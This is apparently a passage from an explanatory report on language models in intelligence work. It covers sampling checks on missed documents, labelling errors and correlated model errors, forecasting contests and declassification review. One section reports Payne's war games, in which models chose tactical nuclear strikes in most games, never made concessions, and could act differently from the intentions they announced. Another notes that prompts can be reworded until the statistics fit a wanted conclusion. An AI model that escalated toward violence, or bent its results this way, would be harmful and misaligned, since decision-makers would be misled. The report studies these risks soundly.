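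Precision can still be good when the base rate is low. Cormack and Grossman point to tests from 2009 on 569,034 emails, in which technology-assisted review reached a precision of 67 to 88 per cent even though only 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of the emails were relevant. Precision depends on how rarely the process raises a false alarm, and when relevant material is rare, even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate is high.

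### What a random check can find

False alarms at least reach a reader. The 50 missed documents lie among 97,070 that nobody plans to open, and the obvious remedy is to read a random 1,000 of those. Each missed document has about a 99 per cent chance of staying out of the sample. For the check to find none, all 50 must stay out, and the probability of that is

(1 − 1,000/97,070)^50 ≈ 0.60.

So the check will more likely than not turn up nothing, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the model missed nothing. Even if the model had missed 290 relevant documents, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, an empty sample therefore shows only that the model missed no more than about 290, and recall could be as low as 77 per cent. To rule out 50 misses with the same confidence, the analyst would have to read about 5,600 unflagged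 documents, nearly twice as many as the model flagged, and find nothing relevant.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading only the documents a model flagged, however many, cannot put a useful limit on what the model missed. It also proves that the number of unflagged documents to read grows in proportion to the size of the unflagged pile divided by the number of misses the checkers will tolerate. A more elaborate sampling scheme can improve on simple random sampling only by a constant factor.

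If only 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, a guarantee that missed relevant documents make up no more than 0.5 per cent of the whole collection allows the model to miss half of the relevant documents. The guarantee also holds only if the unit sets its filter and its checking rule before it looks at the sample. If an analyst finds a missed message and rewrites the instruction to catch it, the unit needs a fresh sample to measure the improved filter.

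### The 10,000 hours

A figure Gabbard gave in June 2025 shows how little time may be left for such checks. According to ODNI's transcript, one person now gets through 10,000 hours of media in one hour, a job that used to take eight people 48 hours. Those eight people had at most 384 working hours between them, enough to play 3.8 per cent of the material at normal speed. One person in one hour can play 0.01 per cent. At double speed, the shares would be 7.7 and 0.02 per cent. All these shares assume that no time is spent writing down the findings.

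The one person could spend the whole hour checking the software's rejections by playing sixty one-minute clips chosen at random from them. If none were of interest, the person could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the rejected material was. If the software had rejected nearly everything, that could still be some 500 hours.

A person with one hour for 10,000 hours of media can check perhaps one or two dozen findings and has to accept the rest unchecked. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that using model output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to ExecutiveGov, though he was talking about a different agency and mainly about compliance with the law. The lack of checking does not prove that the old method was better, since software may at least process all of the recordings.

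### How labelling errors change conclusions

Analysts often use a table of labels to make comparisons, such as whether talk of drone parts increased after new sanctions, or whether one militia discusses the parts more than another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on such comparisons in *Large Language Model Hacking*, where "hacking" means distorting statistics, not breaking into computers. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with several wordings of each instruction, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with the models'. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

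The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time, and the smallest about half the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to false findings and missed ones. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones, and even GPT-4o, the best of them, reversed the direction of about 4 per cent of the real differences. Accurate labelling made wrong conclusions less common but did not eliminate them. In one task, a model scored 96 per cent on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions 16 per cent of the time.

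Some of these errors are less alarming than they sound, because Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it falls on the other side of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A tiny change in the labels can cause this when a result is close to the threshold. Error rates were highest there, at up to about 70 per cent, but they remained substantial for results far from it.

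The models are also old. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, a group that includes Canadian defence researchers, tested 11 models on investigating computer break-ins and sorting real alerts from false ones in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did far better than their predecessors, especially on complex tasks, but still had plenty of room for improvement. Newer models presumably make fewer labelling errors too, so the 31 per cent figure is not an estimate for a model an agency would use today.

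Another result from Baumann and colleagues will probably stay relevant for longer. In 94 per cent of cases where the human labels showed no real difference, at least one combination of model and wording produced a "significant" one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70 per cent. An office under pressure to support a conclusion could therefore reword its instruction until the results fit, and the final version would look sound. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and the wording in advance and reporting every combination tried. An intelligence agency could do the same in its internal records.

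### Why shared errors are worse than scattered ones

Which records are mislabelled matters more than how many. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which mostly weakens the patterns in the data, from systematic error, which pushes them in one direction. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulate 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug, and find that the least accurate of three labellers distorts the estimate of the drug's effect the least. The true effect on allergic reactions is 1.0 on the scale they use. A labeller that gets 15 per cent of the records wrong at random produces an estimate of 0.62. One that is 93.6 per cent accurate but tends to overlook reactions among patients who took the drug produces an estimate of 0.37, and one that is 93.8 per cent accurate but overlooks reactions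 mainly among the other patients produces 1.43.

Yang and Wang found the same problem in real material similar to what an intelligence analyst handles. An earlier study had used human labellers to show that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more in connection with good economic news than with bad. Yang and Wang had eight models relabel the broadcasts. Some confirmed the finding, but two reversed it, linking officials more often with bad news. One of those two labelled half of all the news items differently from a model that confirmed the finding. An analyst using a single model would not have known that another model could give the opposite result.

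Shared errors also remove the protection that comes from having many documents. Suppose ten messages mention the same shipment and the model has a 5 per cent chance of missing each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same code word and the model either recognises it every time or never does, the chance is 5 per cent. A batch run makes shared errors more likely because one model applies the same instruction to every document. These errors may also be most common in the messages that matter most, since people with something to hide are the most likely to use unusual words.

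### Gold-standard samples

A gold-standard sample is a random set of documents that experts label by hand. A unit can use it to estimate the model's precision and recall and to correct its totals. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a family of correction methods, including prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of that method, the unit takes the share of the whole collection that the model flagged and subtracts the difference between the model's share and the experts' share in the sample. In the drone example, the model flags 2.93 per cent of the collection. If it also flags 2.93 per cent of the sample and the experts find 1 per cent of the sample relevant, the unit subtracts 1.93 percentage points and the corrected share is 1 per cent. The correction works even if the model's errors are systematic, provided the sample is random and the experts are right.

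Advice on the size of the sample varies. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests 5 to 10 per cent of the collection, which would mean reading 5,000 to 10,000 of the drone documents. Baumann and colleagues did surprisingly well with fewer labels. Using 100 human labels and ignoring the models, they reduced false findings to about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent or more when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 per cent. Statistical corrections also reduced false findings, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. A scientist may accept that trade-off, but an agency watching for the first signs of an attack probably shouldn't.

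Experts make mistakes too. In the opioid case, junior lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those the junior lawyers had accepted. In an earlier study that Cormack and Grossman cite, an archivist judged the same records at different times, and the documents accepted both times made up only 60 to 81 per cent of those accepted at least once. So a recall of 88 per cent means that the tool found 88 per cent of the documents that one particular expert considered relevant. Having two experts label part of the sample separately would show how much of the model's apparent error comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant.

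The unit also can't use the sample to recover a particular document. It may estimate from the sample that about 50 relevant messages are missing. That is enough for a chart of monthly trade, but if one of those messages contains the date of a delivery, the unit still doesn't have that date.

### Second models

Running a second model over the same documents is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

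Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates this overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *k* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and φ was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of those "errors" are matters of opinion. Questions about law leave less room for that excuse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model at 90.5, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the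 questions.

Panels of models sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products in online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every one of its members. The judges' errors overlapped less across model families than within them. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found little practical benefit from mixing families. They had 15 models judge true and false claims, and read the judgments from both the models' answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

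They also suggest a check that needs no expert, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate requests. A model that accepts both "the cargo left before May" and "the cargo left in May or later" must be wrong about one of them. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the data. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

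If a unit is worried about missing something, the best way to use a second model is probably to keep every document that either model flags. In the screening experiment, keeping every paper that either GPT-5.4 run kept would have raised the share of eligible papers found from about 83 to 87 per cent, but it would also have left more papers to read. A person should check the documents on which the models disagree. Agreement between the models is some evidence that they are right, but much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

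### Source links

Each row of the table and each sentence of the summary links to the passage behind it, so an analyst can check a claim in a minute instead of searching through 100,000 documents. The links also help an analyst notice that five entries go back to one informant. A simple program can catch invented quotations by confirming that each quoted passage exists. The program can't tell whether the passage supports the claim, so somebody still has to read it, preferably in the original language if the model worked from a translation. Links don't help with the 50 missed documents, because a document that the model never flagged has no row in the table.

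## Estimating threats with language models

A table of drone-part sales can show who bought engines, from whom and when, but a government will want to know whether any of the buyers will attack someone. Analysts commonly break that question into four parts: whether a group has the means to attack (capability), whether it wants to (intention), whether it will get the chance (opportunity) and, given all three, how likely an attack is (probability).

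Language models can help most with estimating capability, because weapons and money leave traces in documents. An analyst can run a model over a batch of invoices, messages and customs forms to get the information needed to estimate how many drones a group could build. Such runs handle code words poorly, a problem that the intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), is working on. IARPA's *DECIPHER* describes a programme to detect new slang and coded language in large collections of text and speech.

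Opportunity depends largely on timing. A border post may stand empty for an hour between shifts, so it matters whether smugglers arrive before or after the guards leave. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* reports on tests of how well 13 models reason about time for intelligence analysis. Many of the models struggled to put events in the right order.

Intention is the hardest part of a threat to estimate, for people as well as models. A leader may lie about it, change it overnight or not have formed it yet. The best evidence often comes from informants close to the leader, who may be getting harder to trust. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, warns that an informant can give a language model names, organisational details and old reports, and get back plausible stories to sell. Mulligan thinks some informants may already be doing this. If an agency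 then uses its own model to summarise those stories, the model will probably make them read even better.

A language model can give a probability for any question in seconds. The accuracy of that estimate has to be tested, and analysts also have to put it into words their readers will understand.

### The official scale of probability

In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by one of those officials, argues that they had a duty to decide how likely the attack was and to convey exactly that, even if the Soviet leaders had not yet made up their minds.

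ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires intelligence analysts who express a probability in words to choose a phrase from one of two sets of seven.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
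| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

An analyst who mixes terms from the two sets must note that the terms mean the same thing. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence is. An analyst might judge an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse them.

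Readers don't necessarily share the official meanings. In an older survey that the CIA published, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, both analysts and policymakers most often took "unlikely" to mean 20 per cent, the bottom of its present range. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90 per cent among analysts and 80 per cent among policymakers. A practitioner in The Cipher Brief calls the official scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, meaning less than 30 per cent of the time, a range that spans three different phrases on that scale.

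The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers rated the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's scale for analytic writing and compared it with the work of human analysts. The models struggled to express uncertainty, describe the quality of sources and separate facts from assumptions and judgments.

An agency could deal with part of this by having the model output a probability and an ordinary program convert it to the matching phrase. "Likely" would then always mean 55 to 80 per cent. The probability could still be wrong, and it may change from 60 to 40 per cent if somebody rewords the question.

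### What an alarm is worth

When attacks are rare, most of a warning system's alarms are false, just as most search results are irrelevant when the documents sought are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1 per cent. A warning system, perhaps a language model that reads each day's intercepts, raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks. It also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet months.

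In 1,000 months there will be about 10 attacks, and the system will catch 9. There will also be 990 quiet months and about 50 false alarms. So an attack follows 9 alarms out of roughly 59, or more exactly

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154.

An alarm raises the chance of an attack to about 15 per cent, fifteen times what it was a month earlier, but that is still "very unlikely" on the official scale. A minister who reads only that phrase may miss the increase, so a good warning would give both the current probability and how much it has changed.

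Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the few attacks the system still misses. If the system caught every attack, the chance of an attack after an alarm would rise from 15 per cent to 17. If it instead raised false alarms in only 1 per cent of quiet months, that chance would rise to 48 per cent, or roughly even. A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise the original 15 per cent to 77. But if both systems use the same intercepts, the second alarm may add almost nothing.

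DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set a goal of forecasting events weeks instead of days ahead with a precision of at least 90 per cent. If precision means the share of alerts that are correct, as it does for results in document searches, that goal is very ambitious for rare events. If the risk of an attack is 1 per cent a month and a system catches 90 per cent of attacks, it could raise only one false alarm in about 990 months without an attack, or 82 years.

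An agency can't wait that long to find out whether a system meets the target, so it would have to test the system on many countries at once or on past crises. Tests on past crises suffer from outcome leakage, because the model's training data may include how those crises ended.

### Simulated foreign leaders

The CIA has built a chatbot to help analysts judge foreign leaders' intentions. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how analysts can talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. CIA teams compile profiles of leaders from secret and public material to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Mulchandani, who had also spoken about Osiris, praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had put the chatbot into use.

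The CIA has not published evidence that its chatbot imitates world leaders accurately, and the tool's low cost is not evidence of accuracy. Nover points out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency did not disclose what technology the chatbot uses, whether contractors worked on it, or how it protects the conversations. One simple way to build such a tool would be to give a model a leader's profile, speeches and past decisions, and instruct it to answer as that leader.

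A tool like that could help an analyst rehearse a negotiation. The analyst could give the simulated president an offer and see what objections it produces. If an objection is new, the analyst can look for evidence that the real president holds it. A bad answer does little harm, because the analyst treats it only as something to investigate.

Treating the answer as evidence would be a mistake, because the chatbot has no information about what the president privately wants beyond what its documents reveal. If analysts have written in the profile that the president fears looking weak, the simulated president will refuse to back down. An analyst who takes this as confirmation is counting the agency's own opinion twice, which is a form of circular reporting. Speeches are also unreliable source material, since leaders often give them to mislead foreign governments.

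Some evidence exists on whether simulated decision-makers behave like real ones, though it concerns experts and not heads of government. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was framed. They also failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. That failure would be serious in a leader simulator, which is useful only if it can distinguish one leader from another.

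Those models are old now, so an agency would need to run its own tests. It could swap the names on two leaders' profiles. If the chatbot's answers depend on the name rather than the profile, it is repeating what its training text contained about a famous person. A harder test would be to record the chatbot's predictions of a leader's next ten decisions and later compare their accuracy with that of the analysts' predictions.

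### Nuclear crises played by models

Payne, of King's College London, ran longer simulated crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

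Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 and GPT-5.2 in 64. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed an already severe choice to the maximum. But no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

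Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of its games with one. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of its games with one.

The models' forecasts of each other's actions were often quite accurate, but they were badly wrong at some decisive moments. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked that turn. Human analysts also make this mistake when a long record of restraint leads them to discount signs of change. A model given the same record could easily reinforce the error.

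These results, including Claude's use of nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, do not measure how likely such outcomes are in a real crisis. Payne had no human players for comparison, and each model played only a few games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Payne considers such simulations powerful, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

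An analyst can safely conclude from a simulation only that some detail may matter. If adding a deadline makes a cautious player reckless, the analyst has reason to ask whether the real leader faces a deadline that nobody has considered.

### Scenarios and rival hypotheses

ICD 203 already requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have severe effects. For the airbase with forty aircraft, an analyst would probably have thought of an attack, an exercise and a bluff. A model might add that another base is under repair, that a storm is coming, or that the president fears a coup and wants loyal squadrons nearby.

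The argument for using models this way is that people tend to stop looking once they find an explanation that fits. Colleagues who have followed a country together for years may all stop at the same one. A model can list twenty alternatives in a minute and make the case for one that nobody in the office wants to defend. The New Hampshire summary gives this some support, since analysis of alternatives was among the tasks the models were rated highest on. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, also see value in the unpredictable scenarios that models produce, because real adversaries do not always behave logically. But their evidence is thin, because they relied heavily on asking Copilot about its own abilities.

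The objection is that most of the extra hypotheses will be wrong and many will be convincing. The models in the New Hampshire summary scored well on clear and logical argument but badly on judging sources, so a well-argued hypothesis may depend on a worthless report.

Suppose the analysts' three hypotheses include the true one 80 per cent of the time, and adding seventeen from a model raises this to 95 per cent. The gain could be enormous if the true explanation is a surprise attack that only the model listed. But each added hypothesis has, on average, less than a 1 per cent chance of being true, and somebody has to examine all seventeen. Adding detail to a hypothesis makes it less likely to be true, though it may make it more convincing. For example, a scenario in which five things must happen, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, has only a 17 per cent chance overall.

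A longer list also doesn't help if analysts ignore what is on it. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes the case of Curveball, whose fabricated account was the source of nearly all American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Officials discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence of fabrication. A model could have included "the source is lying" in its first five ideas without changing any of that.

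IARPA's *REASON* describes the programme of the same name, which is developing software meant to work like a grammar checker while an analyst writes a report. The software points to relevant evidence the analyst has not considered, including contrary evidence, and helps determine which explanation has the strongest support. It does not write the report. IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and have an independent team test whether the reports improve, but its public descriptions contain no results.

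This seems a better use of a model than asking for more ideas, because the analyst gets something to check. An analyst can do the same with any list of hypotheses by asking what each one predicts. If the aircraft are there to escape a storm, they should leave when it passes. If they are there for an attack, the base will probably need more ammunition and medical supplies. The agency can use satellites and informants to check for both.

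A newer programme addresses weaknesses in the models themselves. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort, beginning in 2026, on hallucination, leaks of sensitive information, and sources that are biased or deliberately corrupted. Five organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, are doing the research, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is testing it. In threat estimation, a new hypothesis goes beyond the documents almost by definition, so a hallucination filter that removes every unsupported statement would also remove useful ideas. IARPA therefore wants methods that catch misleading output while interfering as little as possible with correct or plausible inferences.

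### Forecasting contests

A forecast with a probability and a deadline is easier to test than a scenario. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, set the human standard. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that their AI competitors are usually general-purpose models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* tracks the models' progress on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test, where lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from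 October 2024, scored 0.117. A year later Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, which left the best models 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The institute expected them to catch up around November 2026.

Language models seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. The test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, well above the usual 0.05 threshold, which is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

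Live contests give similar results. The spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, had 173 bots and 297 scored questions about events between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer round, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reports that an AI won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time.

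An agency's choice of bot matters. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots did 12.08 points worse than the ten professionals, four of whom finished ahead of every individual bot.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the July result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, made by people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but the two 2026 rounds have made that argument out of date.

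Its complaint about copying is harder to answer. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability, and the models can see that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Such copying makes the scores a poor guide to how a system performs when it has no price to copy, but it doesn't show that people are better than the machines. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price, after allowing for the number tested, though the superforecasters and Cassi came close.

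### From forecasts to warnings

Intelligence agencies often have no market price to consult. For example, there is no public market on whether a particular general will defect, and an agency could hardly start one. The contest results are good evidence that AI can forecast public events about as well as skilled people, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for secret questions, where there are few documents and an adversary may have planted some of them.

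Policymakers also tend to ask what will happen if they do something, such as whether sanctions would make an attack more or less likely. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Attacks may be more common after sanctions only because governments impose sanctions when they already expect an attack.

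Average scores also hide how a system handles rare events. In the earlier example, a forecaster who says 1 per cent every month gets an average Brier score of 0.0099. The warning system that catches 90 per cent of attacks gets 0.0086 if its alarms are correctly converted into probabilities. The difference of 0.0013 is less than a tenth of the improvement that models made on ForecastBench in a year. In a contest, a forecaster who never gives a warning could therefore score almost as well as one who warns of nearly every attack, so an agency should look at missed attacks and false alarms separately.

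Sudden change is also hard for AI to forecast, because much of its strength comes from working out how often similar things have happened before, which helps less when the past is a bad guide. Alexander gives the example of progress in AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, that year, but it did. They could also underestimate a threat that depends on a new weapon or a new kind of cyberattack.

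de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, used to doubt that the machines could compete and now thinks they are close. Still, he argues that a single probability is of little use to somebody with a decision to make, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. AI may help here, because it can answer many follow-up questions quickly. For a 15 per cent alarm, the minister could ask which intercepts set it off, how the estimate would change if one of them were false, and what to look for over the next few days.

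## Analysing historical records

Intelligence agencies hold decades of records, which are a natural place to test a warning system. Officials also review old records to decide which ones the public may see, inspectors and historians use them to judge whether an assessment was reasonable given what its authors knew, and analysts study past crises for help with a present one. When officials use a language model to prepare a release, the worst error is to overlook a secret. In the other two tasks it is hindsight, because the model's training text usually includes the outcome.

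### Reviewing records for release

American agencies must declassify records of lasting value after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption. Jeffery Charlston, who runs these reviews at the State Department, writes in Perspectives on History (2023) that people can't review these records fast enough. The department can review just over one terabyte a year. The Clinton presidential library has about 4 terabytes of digital records, many of which need the department's review, and the Obama library has 250 terabytes.

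A reviewer looks for information that would still do damage, such as the design of a weapon. Sources are harder to spot, because a report can identify an unnamed informant if only three people attended the meeting it describes. The reviewer also looks for private data about living people and for other agencies' secrets, which those agencies must decide on. The reviewer then releases the record, withholds it or blacks out parts of it. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a method in which a program sorts a small batch of documents, a person reads all of them and records a judgment on each, and the program learns from those judgments before it sorts the next batch.

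In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) value recall (finding all the sensitive passages) above precision (avoiding needless redactions), because an agency can lift a redaction later but can't take back a document that people have already downloaded. If one missed item does as much harm as 100 needless redactions, a reviewer should black out every passage with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being sensitive. Applied strictly, that rule would hide a lot of harmless historical material, probably including some that is embarrassing.

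### The Kennedy files

In her June 2025 talk, Gabbard said that her office had released tens of thousands of documents on the assassinations of President John F. Kennedy and Senator Robert F. Kennedy, and that AI tools had made this much faster than having people look at every page. According to ODNI's transcript, one task was to find things that might be sensitive for living relatives. The Hill's *Gabbard: AI used to decide continued JFK files’ classification* reported that AI had helped determine which documents should stay secret, but on this point the transcript has only the phrase "looking at classification and declassification". ODNI also announced that officials had scanned and uploaded more than 10,000 pages on Robert Kennedy by hand.

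The best-known failure came before that talk. On Monday 17 March 2025, President Trump promised to release the remaining John F. Kennedy files the next day. The FBI had done a first review, and Justice Department lawyers then read through the night as "a second set of eyes", according to an ABC News report carried by WMEX. Each lawyer was ordered to review 400 to 500 documents, according to KSL's *Justice Department orders national security lawyers to review JFK documents*. On Tuesday evening the National Archives posted 63,400 pages in two batches, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Featured 2025 JFK Records Releases* (2025).

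The files exposed the Social Security numbers and other private information of more than 400 former congressional staff members and other officials. Davisson (2025) told Congress in *Statement of John Davisson* that the archives had previously published many of the same records with this information blacked out. The Durango Herald reported that the archives began screening the documents after the release, on the Wednesday.

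Nobody has established that AI screened this release. The reports mention only human reviewers, and the White House did not answer when the Associated Press asked why the data was unredacted, according to KSL's *People named in JFK documents not happy personal information was released*. But Gabbard didn't say which batches AI had processed, so her total may include the March files. The episode is much better evidence against rushing a review than against using AI in one.

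Harper, a secrecy specialist at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, asks why nobody used automatic redaction, since Social Security numbers are among the easiest things for software to find. Software would miss some numbers in blurred scans. Officials could also have compared each file with its earlier public version and had a person check every redaction they were about to remove.

### The State Department's cables

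The State Department has published far more about its own system, which sorts diplomatic cables but doesn't write text. In October 2022 its data scientists began training the system on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. Its decisions to declassify a cable were correct 99.29 per cent of the time, and its decisions to keep one secret were correct 81.43 per cent of the time. Charlston explains that the data scientists deliberately made it overprotective.

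For the 1998 cables, people first reviewed a sample, and the data scientists retrained the program on the results to allow for new topics and current sensitivities. The program then scored every cable in 20 minutes. A score near 0 means "likely declassify" and one near 1 means "likely exempt" (State Department slides, 2024).

| Result for the 1998 cables | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 72,891 | 60.0% |
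| Keep classified | 1,427 | 1.2% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 38.9% |
| Total | 121,536 | |

Much of the program's accuracy probably comes from leaving the hard cables to people. But if 0.71 per cent of its 72,891 "declassify" decisions were wrong, as in the 1997 test, it marked about 520 cables for release by mistake. Human reviewers were to confirm the results, but they presumably read only a sample, because the department reported a 60 per cent saving in labour. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about seven of the mistakes.

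"Correct" here means that the program's decision matched that of earlier reviewers, who also make mistakes. The same limitation applies to a State Department official's statement, reported by Federal News Network, that the program was 97 per cent as accurate as humans. By June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the number people had to read by 80 per cent, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still checked quality, labelled new examples and read the cables that the program classified with low confidence. The department gave no count of secrets released by mistake.

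### Experiments on finding sensitive text

Researchers outside government have found the task harder. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained six programs to tell restricted American cables from unrestricted ones, using documents that WikiLeaks had published. A simple program was 99 per cent accurate on the raw cables, but many of them contained marks that revealed the classification, such as "(S)" for Secret at the start of a paragraph. On 16,000 cables without those marks, its accuracy fell to 86 per cent. The most accurate program reached 89 per cent and missed about 13 per cent of the restricted cables.

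State Department reviewers work only with classified cables and have to decide which ones still need to be secret. A classification mark from 1998 shows what an official thought then, so a program that relies on it may keep harmless cables secret.

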